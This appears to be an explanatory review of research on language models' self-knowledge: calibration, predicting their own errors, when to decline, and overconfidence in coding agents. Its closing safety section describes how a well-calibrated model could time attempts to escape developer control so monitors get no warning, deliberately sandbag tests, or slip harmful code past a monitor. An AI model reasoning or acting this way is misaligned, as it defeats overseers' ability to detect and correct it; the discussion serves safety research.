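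A written record can include facts that a model can't easily learn from marks on single answers, such as that it gets 60% of tax questions right or picks the first of two replies 62% of the time. Yin and colleagues found that models could repeat such figures perfectly. Applying them is harder, because the model has to recognise, for example, that a question about a divorce settlement is partly a tax question. A record also can't cover kinds of error that nobody has tested for.

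### Errors the model is sure of

Yax and colleagues conclude that a model may be unable to detect its confident errors on its own. Training text contains false statements, so a model can hold a false belief as firmly as a true one, and both may produce the same internal signal. The model can check an answer against its other beliefs but not directly against the truth.

The arithmetic results suggest that a model can learn where it goes wrong if its answers are marked. After the models trained on similar problems, their confidence followed their accuracy closely, even though highly consistent answers had high accuracy on some problems and low accuracy on others. The marking taught the models which consistent answers to doubt, but it helped only on problems similar to those it covered.

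Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, collected wrong answers that a model had repeated in all 15 of its extra attempts and mixed them with right answers. A method based on consistency was useless for telling them apart, with AUROCs between 0.36 and 0.54. Probes trained on answers marked right or wrong from the same set of questions scored between 0.75 and 0.86, and probes trained on one set and tested on another scored between 0.69 and 0.79.

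The right answers in this test varied slightly more than the wrong ones, so some of the probes' success could come from learning to distrust answers that never varied. But reversing the consistency scores would give an AUROC of at most 0.64, so this can't explain all of their success. The activations seem to contain some trace of many firm errors. The model may not be able to use that trace without help, and a probe needs answers marked right or wrong to find it.

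A second model can also help detect the errors that a model repeats. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B kept repeating one. Adding another model's activations to the probe improved its detection of repeated errors in every model tested. Detecting these errors matters more as models improve, because larger models in the study made fewer scattered errors but about as many repeated ones.

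*(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2025) proves that, in an idealised setting, a detector trained only on true statements usually can't learn to recognise false ones. It can learn to do so if it is also given false statements labelled as false. The proof doesn't establish how many labels a real model would need.

A model may need less outside help to find some of its biases. If it has a tool for questioning fresh copies of itself, it could reorder the options in a multiple-choice question and see whether the answer changes. This check wouldn't find an error that the model makes however the question is worded, such as a false date it learned from thousands of web pages.

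#### Whether a finite system can describe its own limits

Yax and colleagues also give an informal argument that perfect self-knowledge may be impossible. Suppose a system can store *n* bits and uses *m* of them for its knowledge. A complete description of what it does and doesn't know has to fit in the remaining *n* − *m* bits, but that description has to cover both the knowledge and itself, which makes *n* bits in total. They compare this to a map that has to include a complete drawing of itself.

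The argument assumes that the description can't be shortened, which isn't always true. Some short programs print their own complete source code, so a finite system can sometimes contain a full description of itself. But knowing which of its beliefs are false also requires facts about the world that the system may not have, so it probably can't have perfect self-knowledge, however much it can store.

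An incomplete map can still be useful. Recording accuracy to the nearest percentage point takes 7 bits, so a map of 1,000 question types takes 7,000 bits, or less than a kilobyte. A model with 8 billion parameters takes about 4 gigabytes even when compressed to 4 bits per parameter. The developer can also keep the map in a separate file, so it uses none of the model's capacity.

Because the map is small, it lacks detail. It may correctly give 60% for ophthalmology without indicating which 40% of the answers are wrong. The model's consistency might help separate the questions it is unsure about from the rest. Yax and colleagues speculate that combining a general internal signal with knowledge of one's record in familiar subjects may come close to the best self-knowledge possible. Both would still miss an error that the model makes consistently in a subject where it usually does well.

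### When the model or its tools change

A map of a model's errors needs to be redone after an upgrade, and so does anything the model has learned about itself. Suppose a model gets 60% of tax questions right and learns to report 60% confidence on them. If the developer then retrains it until it gets 85% right and its reported confidence doesn't change, that confidence will be 25 points too low. The fine-tuned predictors have the same problem because they learned to describe the model as it was when the researchers collected its answers.

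Retraining can make a model's confidence less reliable even on tasks where its accuracy hardly changes. In experiments by Damani and colleagues, ordinary reinforcement learning left accuracy on new tasks at about 54% but raised calibration error from 0.40 to 0.46. They suggest that their method generalised better partly because the model had to keep adjusting its confidence as it improved. If so, developers should train confidence and ability together instead of training confidence at the end.

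Grading a small sample of answers to new questions can reduce a predictor's calibration error on them. When the predictor in *Generalized Correctness Models* moved from MMLU to a set of trivia questions, it still ranked answers well, with an AUROC of 0.90, but its calibration error was 0.105. The researchers graded 5% of the new set, roughly 700 answers, and used them to adjust the predictor's percentages. The error fell to 0.031.

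This repair works when the ranking is still right and only the percentages have shifted. If retraining makes a model better at tax law and worse at arithmetic, the ranking has changed, and no general adjustment can restore it. The developer then has to test each type of question again. With 100 new questions per type, the margin of error for a model that gets 80% right is about 8 points either way, which is small enough to detect a large change.

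A record of which questions a model gets wrong can go out of date when the model is given documents or tools, even if the model itself hasn't changed. Kadavath and colleagues asked their model which state's rodeo hall of fame dates from 2013, and it estimated an 18% chance that it knew the answer. When they put a Wikipedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame in the prompt, the estimate rose to 78%, although they had never trained the model to take articles into account. Useful hints also raised its confidence on maths problems, and misleading hints raised it less.

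A model that estimates its confidence afresh for each question can take new information into account, which a fixed table of past scores can't. A record showing that a model is bad at long multiplication is wrong once the model gets a calculator, and may lead it to decline questions it could now answer. The model can also make new errors with the calculator, such as typing in the wrong number, which the old record doesn't cover. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* leaves open the problem of confidence in models with tools, which have to judge what they can accomplish as well as what they know. Until someone solves this problem, developers should record the model's version, tools and available documents with each score, and test it again when any of these change.

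## Whether a model acts on what it knows about itself

A model that is only 40% sure of a drug dose may say so and then give the dose anyway. In Nelson and Narens's terms, arriving at the 40% is monitoring, and deciding what to do about it is control. The model could decline to answer, check its work again, or ask a person or a stronger model for help. If it knows that it favours whichever reply comes first when comparing two, it could judge them in both orders. Adjusting for a bias without such a procedure is harder, and prompts that warned models about their biases often had little effect.

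### When to pass

Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one costs *c* points, and passing earns 0. If the model has a probability *p* of being right, answering earns on average:

*p* × 1 − (1 − *p*) × *c* = *p*(1 + *c*) − *c*

This is positive only when *p* is greater than *c*/(1 + *c*), so the model should answer when its confidence is above that cutoff and otherwise pass. When *c* is 3, the cutoff is 75%, as before.

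Take the earlier example of 1,000 questions, where the model is right on 92% of type A and 52% of type B. With a penalty of 3, the scores are:

| Questions answered | Right | Wrong | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 700 of type A | 644 | 56 | 476 |
| 300 of type B | 156 | 144 | −276 |
| All 1,000 | 800 | 200 | 200 |

A model that knows its accuracy on each type of question answers only type A and earns 476 points. A model that gives 80% confidence every time answers everything and earns 200. The second model follows the rule perfectly and is calibrated overall, but it earns 276 fewer points because it can't tell the two types apart.

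The value of this knowledge depends on the penalty for a wrong answer. If the penalty is 1 point, the cutoff is 50% and both models should answer every question. If it is 5 points, the cutoff is 83%, so the model that always reports 80% confidence passes on every question and scores 0, while the other scores 364. If it is more than 11.5 points, both should pass on every question.

Good discrimination isn't enough either. With a 75% cutoff, the earlier model that gave 99% confidence when it was right and 90% when it was wrong would answer every question until someone recalibrated it.

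When a model can ask for help, passing may earn more than 0. If it earns *s* points on average, the cutoff rises to (*c* + *s*)/(1 + *c*). For example, if the model can ask a person who always answers correctly, but each request deducts half a point, *s* is 0.5. With a penalty of 3, the cutoff is then 87.5%, and a model that hands over only type B earns 626 points. If each request deducts 0.2 points instead, *s* is 0.8, the cutoff is 95%, and the model should hand over everything.

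A model can follow the rule only if it knows the penalty. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proposes that tests should tell the model to answer only if its confidence is above a target *t*, and should deduct *t*/(1 − *t*) points for each mistake. This formula is the same rule solved for the penalty, so a target of 75% gives a penalty of 3 points.

### Coding contracts with a penalty for failure

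Barkan and colleagues ran three experiments on whether models can predict their success and use those predictions to make good decisions. In the first, with written reasoning turned off, Llama, GPT and Claude models estimated their chance of solving each of 1,140 short Python tasks, and separately attempted the tasks. The prompt included a warning that a wrong prediction could lead to "a very costly mistake".

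Every model overestimated how many tasks it would solve, but most did better than chance at telling the tasks they would solve from the ones they would fail. More capable Claude models were less overconfident and seemed better at telling the tasks apart, although most of them were worse at this than several Llama and GPT models. The Llama and GPT models showed no such trend.

The second experiment tested whether a model would use these estimates to make decisions. The researchers offered a model nine coding contracts, one after another. For each contract it accepted, it earned $1 if its code was correct and lost $1 if it was incorrect. It could see its earlier contracts and their results. Across 512 such sequences, the model could solve half the tasks, so accepting everything or declining everything would earn nothing on average, while perfect choices would earn $4.50 per sequence.

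Some models learned from failure. Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting about half the contracts by the fifth offer, and its profits rose. The other Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 also earned much more by the end, but GPT-4.1 hardly changed, and its profit stayed near zero. All the models kept predicting success more than half the time, even though they could see that they had failed half their past tasks.

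The improvement came mainly from accepting fewer contracts, since the models became only slightly better at telling good contracts from bad ones. Declining contracts at random would have earned nothing, so the successful models must already have had some idea of which tasks they would fail, and experience made them act on it. However, the researchers chose tasks that nearly all the models had solved or nearly all had failed, so the successful models may only have recognised tasks that are hard for any model.

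#### Were the decisions rational?

Barkan and colleagues also tested whether the models' decisions made sense given their own estimates. They grouped decisions by how much money the model had and, for each group, found the confidence cutoff that best separated accepted contracts from declined ones. These cutoffs correctly predicted most of the decisions.

The researchers then used the cutoffs to work out how much each model valued money. At the cutoff, a rational agent is indifferent between accepting and declining. Suppose a model with no money accepts a contract only if it estimates its chance of success at above 80%. If gaining the first dollar has a value of 1, losing a dollar must have a value of −4, because 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 4 = 0. An agent that cared only about average profit would use a cutoff of 50%. All the models were more cautious than that, which partly made up for their overconfidence.

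The researchers conclude that the decisions were roughly rational and that poor estimates were the main problem. This sense of "rational" is fairly weak, because the researchers fitted the cutoffs to the decisions, so a model with a needlessly high cutoff would still count as rational. The models also wrote their confidence immediately before their decision in the same reply, so they may have made one match the other.

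*Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) tested Google's Gemma 3 on factual questions and found that its stated confidence varied much more with whether it answered or passed than with whether it was right. A model's stated confidence can therefore closely match its decisions but be a poor guide to its errors.

#### Confidence during a longer task

In the third experiment, ten OpenAI and Claude models tried to fix bugs in real software. The researchers ran 499 of the test's 500 tasks. A model could use up to 70 tool calls, such as running a command, and estimated its chance of success after each one. In the prompt, the researchers told each model that they were evaluating the accuracy of its estimates, not its success at the task.

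All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, even though they were learning more about the fault. Their confidence rose quickly on tasks they went on to solve, which at first made their estimates better at separating those tasks from the ones they would fail. Then their confidence slowly rose on the tasks they would fail too, and the improvement disappeared. Only GPT-4o became much less overconfident. Four of the ten models were significantly better at recognising their failures at the end than after the first step, and the models that reasoned in writing did no better than the others.

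### When the penalty changes

Barkan and colleagues kept the penalty at $1, so their results can't show whether models become more cautious when the penalty is higher. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) varied the penalty for a wrong answer from 0.1 to 100 points, with 1 point for a right answer and 0 for passing. The models, which included GPT-5-mini and Gemini 3 Flash, almost never passed, even when the penalty was so high that they should have passed on most questions. Telling them to use their confidence to decide whether to answer made almost no difference.

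The researchers then had software apply the passing rule to each model's stated confidence. On a set of very hard questions with penalties of 10 or more, this improved the scores of all ten models compared, so their stated confidence contained useful information that the models weren't using. But all ten scores were still negative, and passing on every question would have earned zero. The models were so overconfident that the software still answered too many questions.

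This result is compatible with the finding that models decide rationally. Barkan and colleagues found that a model has a fairly consistent cutoff, and Wang and colleagues found that it doesn't move that cutoff when the penalty changes. The coding prompt also repeatedly urged models to decline contracts they weren't sure about, which probably made them more willing to do so.

Models do better when the prompt gives the cutoff directly. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026) measured the confidence of four models on multiple-choice questions without letting them pass, then repeated the questions with passing allowed. The original confidence predicted which questions each model would pass on. Here the models couldn't have adjusted their confidence to fit the decision, because it was measured before they were allowed to pass.

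When the researchers told GPT-4o to pass on any question where its confidence fell below a stated cutoff, it passed more often as they raised the cutoff. It was also far too cautious. When it was 80% confident, it passed about half the time at a cutoff of only about 46%, even though the instruction called for an answer. Gemma 3 almost entirely ignored the same instruction until the researchers reworded it, so a model's failure to pass may partly reflect the prompt.

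They also changed Gemma's confidence directly by adding a pattern to its activations. Gemma passed on 66.5% of questions with the strongest low-confidence pattern and 7% with the strongest high-confidence one. This is some of the best evidence that an internal signal controls whether Gemma answers or passes, but they built the pattern by comparing cases where Gemma strongly preferred an answer over passing with cases where it barely did. The pattern may therefore represent a preference for answering as well as confidence in the answer.

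#### Training a model to follow a stated cutoff

*Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a small Qwen model trained to follow whatever confidence cutoff the prompt gives. An earlier attempt by other researchers had failed, and the paper traces the failure to a common step in reinforcement learning. In that step, the training compares several attempts at the same question and divides their rewards by how spread out those rewards are.

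Suppose half the attempts at a question are wrong and half are passes. A pass is always rewarded 0, while a wrong answer is rewarded −1 with a 50% cutoff and −9 with a 90% cutoff. After the division, the gap between a wrong answer and a pass is the same for both cutoffs, so the model doesn't learn that a wrong answer is penalized nine times as heavily at 90%. He and colleagues removed the division. They also scaled down the rewards for high cutoffs, because very large penalties make training unstable. This scaling doesn't change when the model should pass, because it multiplies every reward for a given cutoff by the same positive number.

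As the stated cutoff rose from 10% to 90%, the share of questions the trained model declined to answer rose from about 19% to about 49%, and its accuracy on the rest rose from about 68% to 81%. The model had learned to adjust to the cutoff, but its accuracy at the 90% setting was still well short of 90%, so it needs to get better both at judging whether its answers are right and at acting on those judgements.

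### Newer models on long tasks

*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 on 100 difficult software tasks. For each task, separate copies of the model estimated the chance of success before work began, partway through, and after reading the finished code. Another copy had to search the finished code for bugs before giving its estimate.

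| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual success | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Average prediction after an ordinary review | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| AUROC before the work | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| AUROC after an ordinary review | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| AUROC after a search for bugs | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.64 |

All three models were very overconfident, and seeing the finished code didn't help them recognise failures. If anything, they judged their chances slightly worse after seeing the code than before starting work, though the differences are too small to be reliable with 100 tasks. A plausible-looking solution may reassure a reviewer who would otherwise have considered how hard the task was.

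The models often became less confident partway through a task. Claude's average estimate of its chance of success fell from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% at three quarters. But it fell about as much on tasks that would succeed as on those that would fail, so stopping whenever confidence dropped would have ended successful attempts as well as failing ones.

Asking the models to look for bugs reduced overconfidence in all three. GPT's estimates fell by about the same amount on good and bad code, so a developer could get the same benefit by lowering the numbers. Gemini and Claude lowered their estimates more on bad code, which would be an improvement in monitoring, but the evidence for this is weak. The search cost $0.52 per task, compared with $0.23 for an ordinary review. The extra cost could be well worth paying before changing a bank's software, for example.

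Other tests suggest that newer models have improved more at estimating their overall success rate than at predicting which tasks they will fail. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) found that recent models, especially Claude models, were much better calibrated than earlier ones. But on GAIA, a set of tasks for AI assistants, their discrimination (how well their confidence separates successes from failures) had stayed the same or become worse.

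Part of the problem may be that models rely on the wrong signs. In *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026), five OpenAI coding agents, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, tried to reproduce published research. Their confidence varied with the number of errors their commands had produced, but that number did not correlate with success. An agent can run into many errors and fix them all, or run into none while calculating the wrong thing.

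AI companies have released stronger models since these tests, and researchers will need harder tasks to tell whether those models know themselves any better.

### Noticing a fault without fixing it

Some questions have no answer a model could reasonably give. If someone asks how much medicine to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram but leaves out the dog's weight, the model should ask for the weight. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on 20 sets of questions, including ones with missing information, false assumptions or no known answer. A model could pass by saying it didn't know, asking for details or pointing out the problem.

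Larger models were barely better than smaller ones at declining to answer when they should. Two reasoning models answered more of the answerable questions correctly than the ordinary models they were trained from, but were 24% worse on average at declining when they should. Longer reasoning generally didn't help, and sometimes made them worse. When a question lacked necessary information, they often invented it and then solved the resulting problem.

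The models expressed more doubt in their written reasoning than in their final answers, which could mean that they noticed a question had no answer and answered anyway. But some of that doubt was probably habit, because they also expressed doubt about questions that did have answers. This was especially true of a model trained to write "Wait" and criticise itself. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) gives stronger evidence that models notice unanswerable questions, finding that reasoning models internally distinguish solvable from unsolvable problems but often fail to say so.

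A system prompt describing when to pass helped both kinds of model, so better instructions can improve control without retraining. The models in these studies date from 2025 or earlier. Recognising that a question lacks information is also different from knowing one's own weaknesses, since nobody could answer the dog question without the weight.

#### Reviews that agents didn't act on

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) studied a task where a model had days to respond to criticism. They took the main research questions from two unpublished papers and gave each to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8. Each agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, and separate computing power for experiments. It had to write a paper good enough for a leading AI conference. The original researchers then reviewed the agents' papers.

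The agents handled the engineering well, but the experts clearly rejected both papers, giving them 2 and 1 out of 6. A separate copy of the model, shown only the paper and a review form, also reviewed the drafts. It never recommended acceptance, and it raised many of the same objections as the experts. One expert criticised an agent for concluding that no useful signal existed after testing a few. The copy made nearly the same point in its review, that failing with six hand-designed statistics doesn't show that nothing would work.

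The agents responded by adding caveats and making smaller claims instead of designing better experiments. One rejected all six approaches it had considered within 14 hours and never tried a fundamentally different one, though it had about 110 hours left. Both agents left more than half of their $3,000 unspent. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one project with GPT-5.6 Sol, it ran out of money instead of time, but also failed to run adequate experiments.

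The agents had the criticism in writing, so not being told about the faults can't be the only reason they failed. They may have been unable to think of better experiments, which would be a lack of research ability more than of control. The reviews also mixed serious faults with many minor ones, and the agents treated them as about equally important. If a researcher can list 30 faults in a paper but can't tell which one ruins it, their monitoring has an important gap too.

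The study covered only two research questions, and both led to bad papers, so it can't show whether the AI reviewer would have recognised a good one or might reject everything. The experts also knew that an AI had written the papers, and Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of them were already known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself explosively. The evidence that the agents failed to act on criticism is still fairly convincing, because the logs record what they did after each review.

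### What this means for safety

A model that knows when it is likely to fail, and acts on that knowledge, should cause fewer accidents. It could ask a nurse to confirm a dose, or stop before it deletes the wrong files. Johnson and colleagues expect better metacognition to make AI systems more reliable in this way.

Acting on what it knows about itself could also make a model's behaviour steadier. People often feel an urge to shout at someone but stop themselves because they know they would regret it. A coding model that is about to cheat on a test of its code might likewise stop if it checked the plan against its instructions and the rest of its training. Models that catch their own errors would be more useful for research on AI safety, where a persuasive but wrong argument could do a lot of harm.

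Checking its actions against its own goals makes a model safer only if those goals are good enough. A model with harmful goals could use the same checks to pursue them more consistently. Getting better at catching their own errors would also make models more capable in general and could speed up the development of more powerful ones.

Barkan and colleagues point out that a criminal could benefit from a model that knows when it will fail. A failed cyberattack may alert the victim, so a model that attempts only the attacks likely to succeed is more dangerous than one that attempts them all. The same applies to a model trying to escape its developer's control. Suppose getting caught would be 99 times as bad for it as success would be good. By the passing rule, it should act only when it is more than 99% sure of success. If it is overconfident and succeeds only 80% of the time, the developer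 catches one attempt in five. If it knew its true chances, it would wait, and the developer would get no warning.

A model might also deliberately do badly on a test to hide what it can do, which researchers call sandbagging. Suppose it aims to get 45 of 100 questions right and estimates that it has a 90% chance of getting each one right if it tries. So it tries 50 and deliberately gets the rest wrong. If its real chance is 60%, it gets only 30 right. Barkan and colleagues think that current models would miss their targets by enough for developers to notice, but they warn that calibration could improve quickly.

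Developers probably shouldn't keep models overconfident in order to catch the dangerous ones. Overconfidence regularly causes mistakes in ordinary use, and it is a poor safeguard because training for better calibration could remove it. But better self-knowledge can also make a dangerous model harder to catch. Barkan and colleagues suggest testing whether models can predict their success at dangerous tasks, such as getting harmful code past a monitor. If a model becomes much better at this, developers can no longer rely on clumsy early attempts to expose it.
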